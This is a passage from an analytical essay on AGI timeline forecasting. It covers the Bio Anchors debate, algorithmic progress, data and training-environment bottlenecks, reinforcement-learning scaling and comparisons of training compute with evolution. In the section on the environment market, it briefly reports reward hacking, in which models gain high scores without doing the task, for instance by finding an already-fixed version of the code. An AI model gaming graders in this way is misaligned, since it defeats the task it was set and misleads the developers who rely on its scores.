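Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as imaginary conversations. The first is with Moravec, who in 1988 projected that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. As quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky says that Moravec's biology may have been fine, but that he was wrong to assume a known amount of computing power would produce a known result.

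Yudkowsky thinks Bio Anchors repeats this mistake with more parameters. The first successful AGI may come from a method for which "how many examples per parameter" isn't a meaningful question, for instance because an important part of the system is not a neural network. He expects Cotra's estimates to be "wildly inapplicable" to that method. He is equally dismissive of estimates based on evolution, and recalls coming across one in about 2006 and finding it absurdly large. He thinks such figures appeal mainly because people can produce them without any idea of how to design a mind.

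The essay also cites Platt's law, a half-joking observation that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's report came out in 2020 with a median of 2050. Yudkowsky suspects she had enough freedom in choosing her inputs to arrive at the date people find comfortable.

Karnofsky concedes that nobody is likely to build transformative AI through the kind of brute-force training that Bio Anchors describes, and that the report leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. He contrasts it with a climate model, which is meant to pinpoint temperature by including every major influence on it. In his view, Bio Anchors only helps to identify which dates would be surprising. Cotra herself treated her median as a rough central estimate because she thought other considerations, including obstacles she hadn't modelled, roughly offset the reasons to expect AI sooner.

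Karnofsky turns this into probabilities fairly informally. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, because by then developers should be able to afford training runs that look absurdly large, and they will have had decades to solve other problems. On most topics he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60 or 65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such an extraordinary claim carries a burden of proof. He could sympathise with estimates anywhere from 25% to 75%. He gives a probability of at least 10% by 2036 and about two in three by 2100.

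*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that past forecasts fit Platt's law, the thirty-year pattern, less well than Yudkowsky suggests. People also drew quite different conclusions from the same report. Karnofsky's median was 40 years away, and some people he knew had medians of 15 years or less. He also argues that if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as he thinks Yudkowsky would predict, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for a technology that nobody knew how to build.

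Karnofsky makes the stronger case about what the report claims, but an upper bound of this kind can only give people a reason to expect AGI before some date. It doesn't give them a reason to expect AGI as late as that date. He acknowledges that Bio Anchors offers no positive argument for longer timelines to someone who has short timelines for other reasons.

The bound is also weaker for the evolution anchor than Karnofsky suggests. He writes that by 2100, on the report's projections, people will be able to afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. But according to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. A dollar bought at most about 1e17 FLOP in 2020, so it would eventually buy at most about 1e23. At that price, 1e41 physical FLOP would cost $1e18, about 10,000 times what the world economy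 now produces in a year. The projection holds only if better algorithms reduce the computation needed by the remaining orders of magnitude. Developers using those algorithms would not be repeating evolution, so Yudkowsky's question about whether their method works at all would apply again.

### What happened to the forecast

By February 2026, when Astral Codex Ten published its retrospective, most AI forecasters no longer found a median of around 2050 plausible. The retrospective gives the usual range as the late 2020s to the 2040s. It attributes most of the error to one input, the rate at which algorithms improve.

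Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards a transformative model would be slower than progress on a narrow benchmark, so she assumed a halving every two to three years. This lowered the annual efficiency gain from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.3, whereas Epoch AI later estimated 3.0 for frontier models. Later research suggested that the apparent rate can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

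An error like this compounds. Over 30 years, growth of 1.3 times a year comes to between three and four orders of magnitude, and growth of 3.0 times a year comes to 14. The difference is larger than the gap between Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis and the evolution anchor.

Cotra and Tom Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI estimates the same growth rate for physical computation alone. Davidson's 2023 update of the model added the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

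A rough calculation with Cotra's numbers gives a similar date. GPT-3 used about 1e23 FLOP in 2020, and her medium-horizon median is 3e34, or 11.5 orders of magnitude more. Growth of 10.7 times a year would close that gap in 11 years, by 2031, while growth of 3.6 times a year would take 21 years, until 2041. Her actual median was later than both because she expected spending to grow and prices to fall more slowly after the first few years.

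The choice of anchors mattered much less. Astral Codex Ten notes that removing all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Moving the evolution anchor likewise has little effect on the mixture. With the even spread, by contrast, an error in the bound affects every probability, and an error in the growth rate then affects every date.

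According to the retrospective, Yudkowsky was partly right. The new paradigm that was supposed to make the calculation irrelevant had not appeared, and scaling had continued to work fairly predictably. He had also suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Developers have changed the design and training a good deal since then, but models of that general type have gone much further. He was right, however, that 2050 was too late a date. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed sooner or somebody would find something better, and the first seems to be happening.

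Cotra's model gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as forecasters' current median. The retrospective quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. He had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve. The same criticism applies to the table of years above. If effective compute could plausibly grow anywhere from 3 to 15 times a year, the four orders of magnitude that carry a 29% chance of AGI would take between three and eight years. Epoch AI also notes that part of the threefold gain from algorithms comes from improvements in data, so that rate depends on developers continuing to find better training data.

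## Allowing for data and environments that arrive later than computing power

The dates in the last section assume that developers will have suitable data and environments as soon as they can afford the computation. Cotra wrote that a precise forecast would lower her probabilities somewhat, to allow for the chance that datasets and environments are not available by the time the computation is. greghb's objection started from that sentence, because the reduction could be large.

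### The later of two dates

A project needs both enough computation and something to train on, so it can't succeed before the later of the two arrives. Let C be the year in which developers have enough computation, and D the year in which they have the data and environments. AGI then arrives in the year T = max(C, D), and the probability that it arrives by year t is

P(T ≤ t) = P(C ≤ t) × P(D ≤ t | C ≤ t).

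The second probability on the right is the chance that environments are ready by year t, given that there is enough computation by then. Suppose there is a 60% chance of enough computation by a certain year. The chance of AGI by that year is then 30% if the second probability is 50%, and 54% if it is 90%. The same correction reduces the last section's 29% chance of AGI within about four years to 14% or 26%.

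The second probability should rise with t, because people have longer to build whatever is missing. Here is an example with made-up figures:

| Years from now | Computation is enough | Environments are ready, given that | AGI has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 20 | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| 40 | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The median moves from about 17 years to about 25, but the chance of AGI within 40 years falls by only eight percentage points. Multiplying every row by 50% would be much more pessimistic, because it would imply that half of the worlds with enough computation still lack environments after 40 years.

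It is also a mistake to estimate the two dates separately and multiply, because spending affects both. Suppose an investment boom and a slump are equally likely. In a boom, there is a 90% chance that computation is enough by a given year and an 80% chance that environments are ready. In a slump, the chances are 30% and 20%. The averages are 60% and 50%, which multiply to 30%. But the correct answer is

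0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 39%.

If there is enough computation, there has probably been a boom, which raises the second probability from 50% to 65%. A shortage of environments also makes chips less useful, so developers would buy fewer of them, which links the dates further. Forecasters should therefore imagine that some company can already afford the computation, and ask what it would have available to train on.

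### Whether money can buy data

Kokotajlo thought the second probability was high because companies can usually get more data by paying for it. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could also spend $1 billion on data, enough to pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build environments and collect examples. He added that this has to work for only one task, provided that automating it would be transformative or dangerous.

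greghb replied that the cases where money has bought data are a biased sample. Researchers have paid for translated sentences and captioned videos because these are easy to commission. Transformative tasks are hard, and it may be just as hard to create data from which a model could learn them. greghb accepted that research might solve this, but thought that a forecaster who simply assumes so might as well treat the rest of the model just as loosely.

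greghb also doubted that a large number of candidate tasks helps much. In computer science, a fast method for any one of the problems called NP-complete would give a fast method for all of them, and some people suspect that the hard tasks of intelligence are related in a similar way. For example, a system that can answer any question can also translate, because somebody can ask it how to say a sentence in French. This matters for the arithmetic. Suppose there are five candidate tasks, and for each there is a 30% chance that money can buy the right data. If the tasks are independent, the chance that at least one works out is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is still 30%.

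The translation example supports only part of this, since a system that translates may not be able to answer questions. Karnofsky had another reason to doubt that one task is enough. If automating any one of five or more independent tasks would transform the economy, it would be hard to explain why such transformations have been so rare.

They also disagreed about what past progress implied. greghb, writing in 2021, thought there had been almost no progress on language datasets in ten years. Kokotajlo asked whether greghb therefore expected none in the next ten, and had a timeline of 50 years. greghb gave no date, because a decade of almost no progress doesn't show when progress will speed up. A forecaster would have to use general methods for predicting breakthroughs, which Bio Anchors was meant to avoid.

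The line may also have been flat because researchers didn't need anything better. A comment on Ngo's essay *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* points out that GPT-3's training did not make even one full pass through its collection of text. It adds that a program learning from a game produces its own data as it plays, so more computation means more data. This described 2020 well, but it doesn't cover what happens once developers have used up the text and their programs have mastered the games.

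Finally, Kokotajlo argued that Cotra's model already covers the risk. He interpreted her 10% for "more than any of these hypotheses" as including perhaps 5% for a severe shortage of data or environments, and suggested that anyone more worried could raise the 10% to 25% in her spreadsheet. But Cotra defined the 10% on the assumption that developers have the data they need. Raising it also models a delay poorly, because it multiplies every probability by 75/90. Her 47% by 2050 becomes 39% and her 78% by 2100 becomes 65%, whereas a ten-year delay would lower the first figure a lot and the second only a little.

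Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of the details. He called this one of the most compelling objections to Bio Anchors, thought data and environments could plausibly be a major obstacle, and said the report would be much stronger if it had more to say about them. He still kept the report's estimates. Computation was the scarce resource at the time, and he expected developers to concentrate on data if that became scarce instead. He guessed that if some way to get the data was not prohibitively difficult, people would find it within the report's time frames.

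If Kokotajlo and Karnofsky are right, spending should shift toward data as text runs short, and models should keep improving. If greghb is right, spending may still shift, but models should improve mostly on tasks that are easy to specify.

### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed estimate of the stock of usable public text written by people: about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes an allowance for training on the same text several times. The paper gave an 80% chance that developers would fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032.

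Performance for a given amount of computation is best at about 20 training tokens per parameter. With 300 trillion tokens, the model would have 15 trillion parameters, and at the usual six operations per parameter per token, training it would take about 3e28 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues estimated 5e28 FLOP and expected developers to reach that level in 2028. That date still looks about right, because the largest run known to Epoch AI in 2025 used a hundredth as much computation, and at fivefold annual growth, training runs would reach 5e28 FLOP in just under three years.

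Developers can use up the text earlier or later than this. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so companies with many users often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. At five times that ratio, they would run out of text in 2027. They can also keep enlarging the model without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would provide the equivalent of at most another two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains level off.

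Text alone therefore supports scaling to 5e28 FLOP, or to the equivalent of about 5e30 FLOP with oversized models. Under the last section's even spread from 1e27 to 1e41 FLOP, the first amount has a 12% chance of being enough for AGI and the second has a 26% chance. A forecaster who gives AGI a higher probability is relying on other kinds of data, or on methods that learn more from the same text.

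The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and describes datasets as already approaching that limit. Villalobos and colleagues had also estimated 10 trillion in 2022, and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. They later raised the estimate because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better for training than books and scientific papers, which made the stock about five times larger. Repeating the text a few times also turned out to do little harm, which multiplied the stock by another two to five. The higher figure seems more useful for forecasting because it counts what developers can train on. By the rule above, 10 trillion tokens would suit a run of only 3e25 FLOP, and the largest known run is already more than ten times bigger.

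Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on the quantity and quality of text have already somewhat reduced the gains from larger training runs. It adds that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more internet text, but that new techniques kept up the overall pace.

One of these techniques is synthetic data, which models produce themselves. It works best where a program can check the output. A model generates many solutions to a problem in mathematics or programming, the program rejects the wrong ones, and the rest become training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attempts to extend this to other fields by training separate models as checkers, but considers the approach largely theoretical. According to Forethought, training on purely synthetic data often works less well than training on a mixture that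 includes some human data.

### The market in training environments

The other main technique is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader, and the environment supplies the tools and surroundings. The environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with a task to summarise revenue by region and a grader that compares the result with a correct answer. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks.

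In 2021 there was hardly any market for training environments other than games. For a survey in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the companies that supply them. They found four kinds of builders: specialised start-ups, older data companies such as Mercor and Surge AI, the developers' own teams, and software companies that make training versions of their own products. Mathematics and programming environments came first because the answers are easy to check. Office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, is now a major area of growth.

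Barber and Denain report the following prices. The first comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis and the rest from the interviewees:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One very complex programming task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the normal price |

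Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task. This assumes they use the task five times, with 64 attempts each time at $7.50 per attempt. A badly made task wastes that money, so it can make sense to pay as much for a task as for the computation to train on it.

At these prices, the $1 billion in Kokotajlo's example would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Even a very thorough programme looks affordable. If each of 1,000 occupations needed 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each, the total would be $20 billion. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026.

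Spending has grown roughly as Kokotajlo and Karnofsky expected. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to produce training data and tests, had sales of $250 million in its latest month, according to NDTV's November 2026 report *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. That is a rate of $3 billion a year, up from $1 million a little over two years earlier. Inc. Russia reports that Mercor's competitor Handshake has passed $1 billion a year and that Micro1 has reached $500 million.

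These sales cover all kinds of training data and testing, and nobody has published a reliable total for environments alone. A widely repeated figure for China has the same problem. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American companies sell Chinese developers roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this figure covers data labelling in general.

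Developers still spend far more on computation than on data. The three companies' sales add up to about $4.5 billion a year, while Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on computation in one quarter of 2026. Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck, and some researchers cited by Inc. Russia think spending on data could come to equal spending on computation. The present gap could mean that data is not yet the main constraint, or that developers can't find enough good data to buy.

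Some evidence supports the second explanation. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality as the main limit on growth. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Contractors may let a language model do the work for them. Many of the copied websites are too buggy to be useful for training. ChinaTalk likewise warns that developers can waste time and money on poor environments.

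The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution, or find a later version of the code in which a programmer had already fixed it. Builders usually have to revise a grader many times before it is reliable. Reward hacking is a practical form of the earlier problem of training without a test of general intelligence, and it is likely to be worse for tasks where even experts disagree about what a good result is.

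Tasks also have to be neither too easy nor too hard, because training compares attempts at the same task and needs some to succeed and others to fail. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success, and a batch of 128 has a 92% chance. Developers may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, so they have to keep buying new, harder tasks as their models improve.

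Resale and automation make environments easier to supply. A supplier can sell the same environment to several customers at almost no extra cost, and Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* offers ready-made environments within weeks rather than quarters. AI systems can also do more of the building. ChinaTalk reports that an environment loses value over time partly because a developer might as well ask a strong model such as GPT-6 Astra to make one. That model can already make slides well, though, so this example passes on a skill that AI already has. To teach a new skill, somebody still has to design tasks slightly beyond current models' abilities and a grader that recognises success.

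In 2025 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered whether progress would soon jump because models could build good training environments for themselves. He saw no reason to expect a sudden change, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. He also argued that better environments had already driven much of the progress in 2024 and 2025, so extrapolating that progress already counts them. Similarly, someone who estimates the first date using the last section's full growth rate for algorithms has already assumed that training data keeps improving, and should not then lower the second probability for the same risk.

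### Whether reinforcement learning keeps paying

Even plentiful environments help little if models learn little from them. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales very poorly. His main evidence was two graphs of scores on a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. When the model used 100 times as much computation to answer each question, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%.

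The second line is roughly half as steep, so by Ord's estimate a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The training curve for OpenAI's next model, o3, looked similar, with about 10,000 times as much training raising the score from 26% to 88%. Ord combined this with estimates of how thinking time compares with ordinary training, and calculated that matching the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

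Ord attributed reinforcement learning's past success to its low starting point. If it uses 1% as much computation as the initial training on text, ten times as much reinforcement learning adds only 9% to the total. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used about equal amounts of computation for the two. From there, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive, and each further tenfold increase makes it nearly ten times as expensive again. He also thought most of the benefit came from enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning, which developers have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

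Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but considers the evidence thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. The slope can also change with the algorithm. In one study, at a much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled it. OpenAI had little reason to use computation efficiently while reinforcement learning was such a small share of the cost, and Epoch AI thinks more varied tasks and environments have probably improved the returns since then.

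It also argues that the extra cost of longer reasoning is temporary. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December another model needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five at an annual rate. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the overall cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, though benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the smaller models behind this trend.

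Ord also linked the poor scaling to how little a model learns from each attempt. A long attempt at a task may yield a single score, while training on text corrects the model at every token. One commenter pointed out that this explanation is incomplete. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation for the same gain, the curve would shift but keep the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if the disadvantage grew as training continued.

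Models have kept improving since Ord wrote. According to ChinaTalk, the gains from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 came entirely from later stages of training, with the base model unchanged in each case. This counts against a strong version of Ord's argument, but those stages also include learning from worked examples, and the developers have not published how much computation the stages used. His estimate of the slope could still be roughly right for a fixed method.

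Most of this dispute concerns the first date in the two-date model. If reinforcement learning needs more computation for each improvement, C is later, regardless of which environments exist. The second date depends more on how widely a model can apply what it learns. A model that gets better at office work in general after training on spreadsheets needs far fewer environments than one that has to practise every program separately.

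The evidence on this is mixed. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a Scale AI executive says that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer well to other abilities. *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (CNA, 2026) reports that Mercor's co-chief executive expects every company to need a way to train and test AI agents on its own work. All three have a commercial interest in selling more environments, but Forethought, which doesn't sell them, also describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as still fairly limited.

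### When one task might be enough

Forethought gives a more specific version of Kokotajlo's claim that one task is enough, with AI research as the task. If AI systems could do AI research, they might invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, and the shortage of data for other jobs would matter much less. Forethought points out that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero method produced strong players of both. If this is right, the hard tasks are connected, as greghb argued, but the connection makes the data problem easier.

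The data needed to automate AI research might also be easier to get than for most jobs, because AI developers can observe their own researchers. They can record how people choose experiments, write tests and build environments from models' mistakes. But there is little existing data on research judgement. Forethought thinks that if reinforcement learning continues to generalise badly, developers may have to construct data for most parts of the work, which could significantly delay automation.

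Forethought expects smaller delays afterwards. One is that human examples run out. Developers can pay experts to demonstrate what people already do well, but once AI systems surpass the experts, they have to produce better examples themselves. Another is that current models learned about current methods from millions of articles, discussions and pieces of code, and no such material exists yet for a method that an AI system has just invented. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of this phase.

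For the rest of the economy, Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have about 300 years of experience per job. That may be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but no recording would show all of a project that takes longer than four months. Many companies would also resist sharing data that gives them an advantage over competitors, although Forethought expects most of them to agree if offered high prices or exclusive agreements.

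### Evidence that should change the second probability

The most informative evidence would be how well training transfers to unfamiliar work. A developer could train a model on half of a wide range of occupations and test it on the other half. If the model improves almost as much on the occupations it never practised, a forecaster should raise the second probability considerably. If it improves only where it had training environments, the forecaster should lower that probability for AGI as a whole, though perhaps not for programming or AI research.

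A forecaster should also raise it if models learn as much from environments designed by other models as from those designed by experts, particularly for skills that no existing model has. Falling task prices would be encouraging only if the tasks remained as useful for training. It would be a bad sign if graders became less reliable as tasks grew longer, or if developers with plenty of money and chips kept postponing training for lack of suitable tasks.

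Growth in spending on data shows that companies respond to a shortage, as Karnofsky predicted, but they would also spend more if each improvement required a larger number of narrow environments. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how much new ability each dollar buys, which developers don't publish.

On present evidence, a second probability near 90% seems reasonable for software and other work that a program can check, if the year in question is about a decade away. For the full range of intellectual tasks over the next few years, something nearer 50% is easier to defend, because nobody has shown how to build graders for work whose value takes years to appear. Someone who expects automated AI research to produce a much more efficient learner can use a higher figure, as long as the second date includes the time that research takes.

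## Comparing the bound with what trained systems have needed

No developer has yet trained a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can, so nobody knows how much experience AGI requires. But existing systems show how much ability a given amount of experience can produce. These systems were trained on a tiny amount of experience compared with evolution's, and people disagree about what this implies.

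### Trained systems on evolution's scale

Cotra estimates that all nervous systems together performed about 1e25 FLOP/s over the course of evolution. Dividing the total FLOP in a training run by this rate gives the time those nervous systems took to perform the same amount of computation.

Experience needs a different conversion. Cotra's figure of 100 lifetimes for GPT-3's 300 billion tokens implies 3 billion tokens per lifetime, or three tokens per second, day and night, for 32 years. That is slightly slower than the average reading speed, which Cotra puts at about four words per second.

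The same sums work for newer models whose developers publish enough detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, uses 49 billion parameters for each token and learned from more than 32 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this gives:

6 × 4.9e10 × 3.2e13 ≈ 9.4e24 FLOP

3.2e13 tokens ÷ 3e9 tokens per lifetime ≈ 11,000 lifetimes

9.4e24 FLOP ÷ 1e25 FLOP/s ≈ 0.9 seconds of evolution

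Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The only figure available for xAI's Grok 4 is Epoch AI's estimate of the total computation.

| System | Lifetimes of experience | Training computation, FLOP | Equivalent in human upbringings, at 1e24 FLOP each | Equivalent in evolutionary time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 10,000 | 1e23 | 0.1 | 0.01 seconds |
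| GPT-3, 2020 | 100 | 3e23 | 0.3 | 0.03 seconds |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | 5,000 | 3e24 | 3 | 0.3 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 11,000 | 9e24 | 9 | 0.9 seconds |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Not published | 5e26 | 500 | 50 seconds |

The figures for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro leave out reinforcement learning. All the figures for trained systems leave out experiments and failed runs, whereas the count for evolution includes every animal that died without offspring. A more generous comparison would count everything a developer's computers do. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre could perform at most about 2e28 FLOP in a year, an amount that evolution performed in 37 minutes.

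The gap in experience is wider than the gap in computation. Cotra's 1e21 nematodes, living for 1e16 seconds, had 1e37 seconds of experience in total, compared with about 1e13 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is a gap of 24 orders of magnitude, while the gap in computation is 16, because the model does about 1e12 FLOP per second of experience and a nematode does only 1e4. Even a single line of our ancestors, from the first neurons to the present, lived through 600 million years, compared with the roughly 340,000 years a person would need to read the model's training text.

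### What models can do in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 this time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it has been doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

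In mathematics, models have achieved results that no person had. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*.

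These results come from the kinds of work that suit reinforcement learning best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's own tests support this warning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

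Developers' records of their own work also suggest shorter horizons than METR's main figure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data like these to argue that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. OpenAI and METR tested different models on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks clearly doesn't mean that a model can take over any three-day job.

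The failures on easy tasks are stranger. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models tested, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The exam overstates how often models fail at simple things, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one recent model had got wrong. It does show that a system far better than people in some respects can still be worse than a child in others.

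### Whether the bound is simply too high

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, argued in a 2022 reply to Erdil that the evolutionary bound is useless for forecasting because trained systems have gained so much ability from so little computation. In Cannell's view, a good theory should be simple and fit what has already happened. A theory that ties AGI to all of evolution's computation gives no reason to expect deep learning to succeed with such a small fraction of it. Cannell therefore considered the theory too improbable to deserve further thought, and believed that it seriously undermined Bio Anchors as a whole.

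Cannell argued instead that ability depends mostly on the computation used to train a single learner, which for an animal is one lifetime of brain activity. Cannell's estimates run from 1e17 operations for a honeybee to 2e22 for a raven and 1e25 for a person. Training GPT-3 took 3e23. Cannell argued that brains and networks with similar totals have roughly comparable abilities. Cannell extrapolated the growth of training runs to predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2032, and put the probability of AGI by 2032 at 75%.

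Erdil replied that evolution's total was a limit on how much computation might be needed, and that nobody was proposing it as a central estimate. Erdil also thought the record of deep learning was weaker evidence than Cannell supposed. Training runs had grown by six or seven orders of magnitude in ten years, and the resulting progress was compatible with a requirement near 1e40 FLOP. Erdil still thought the requirement was mostly uncertain.

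Erdil is right that a system that succeeds with less computation than an upper bound doesn't contradict the bound. But Cotra also treats 1e41 FLOP as a hypothesis about how much computation developers will need, and gives it 10% of her weight. Cannell's argument counts against that hypothesis. A network with GPT-3's abilities was perhaps not much more surprising if AGI takes 1e41 FLOP than if it takes 1e30, but this is harder to say about a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis.

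The argument also exposes a weakness in spreading probability evenly up to the bound. That method uses only whether a training run produced AGI, so a failed run whose model writes bad poetry counts the same as one whose model does days of programming. If a forecaster spreads probability evenly from 1e27 to 1e41 FLOP, the chance that five more orders of magnitude are enough is 5/14, or 36%. If the abilities of late 2026 are five times as likely when that is true as when it is false, the chance rises to 74%. With a bound of 1e60, it rises from 15% to 47%. The factor of five is invented, and a forecaster could defend anything from two to a hundred. With either bound, evidence about current models changes the forecast more than most disputes about worms and atoms would.

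Some of this evidence also bears on Cotra's horizon lengths. In 2020 Cotra thought that networks trained with short horizons could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work or make it much more efficient, and her examples included scheduling, copy-editing and routine code. Models that learned mainly from text and from tasks lasting minutes or hours now do considerably more than that, which favours her hypotheses with lower requirements. The evidence isn't decisive, because a long METR time horizon doesn't imply a long effective horizon in Cotra's sense. A three-day programming job can have a short effective horizon if the program's tests fail within seconds of each mistake.

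Cannell's model has predicted dates well, but its main claim has fared less well. Training Grok 4 took 50 times Cannell's compute figure for a human brain, and 500 times Cotra's, yet Grok 4 doesn't match the full range of human ability. This doesn't refute the model, because Cannell expected computing power to reach the level of the brain first and software to catch up a little later. One of Cannell's examples also shows that total computation alone doesn't determine what a system learns. The computers that used to secure the cryptocurrency Ethereum performed the equivalent of about 5e28 FLOP over several years, more than any known training run, and learned nothing. Most of evolution's 1e41 FLOP probably contributed little to intelligence either.

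### What the models inherited

On the other reading, the comparison is unfair because language models did not start from nothing. The people who wrote their training text had brains shaped by evolution and had learned from earlier people. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. At 1e24 FLOP each, their brains performed at most 1e35 FLOP, about 200 million times as much as Grok 4's training. Text records only a small but unusually useful part of what they worked out. Even AlphaStar began by imitating recorded games between people.

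*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay by Quintin Pope, explains why this makes such a difference. Like Zador, Pope separates learning within a lifetime from selection between generations. Pope adds that learning within lifetimes involved billions of times more optimisation than changes to the genome did, but nearly all of what was learned was lost with each generation. Once people could pass on what they knew through language, less was lost, and progress sped up enormously with little change in the brain.

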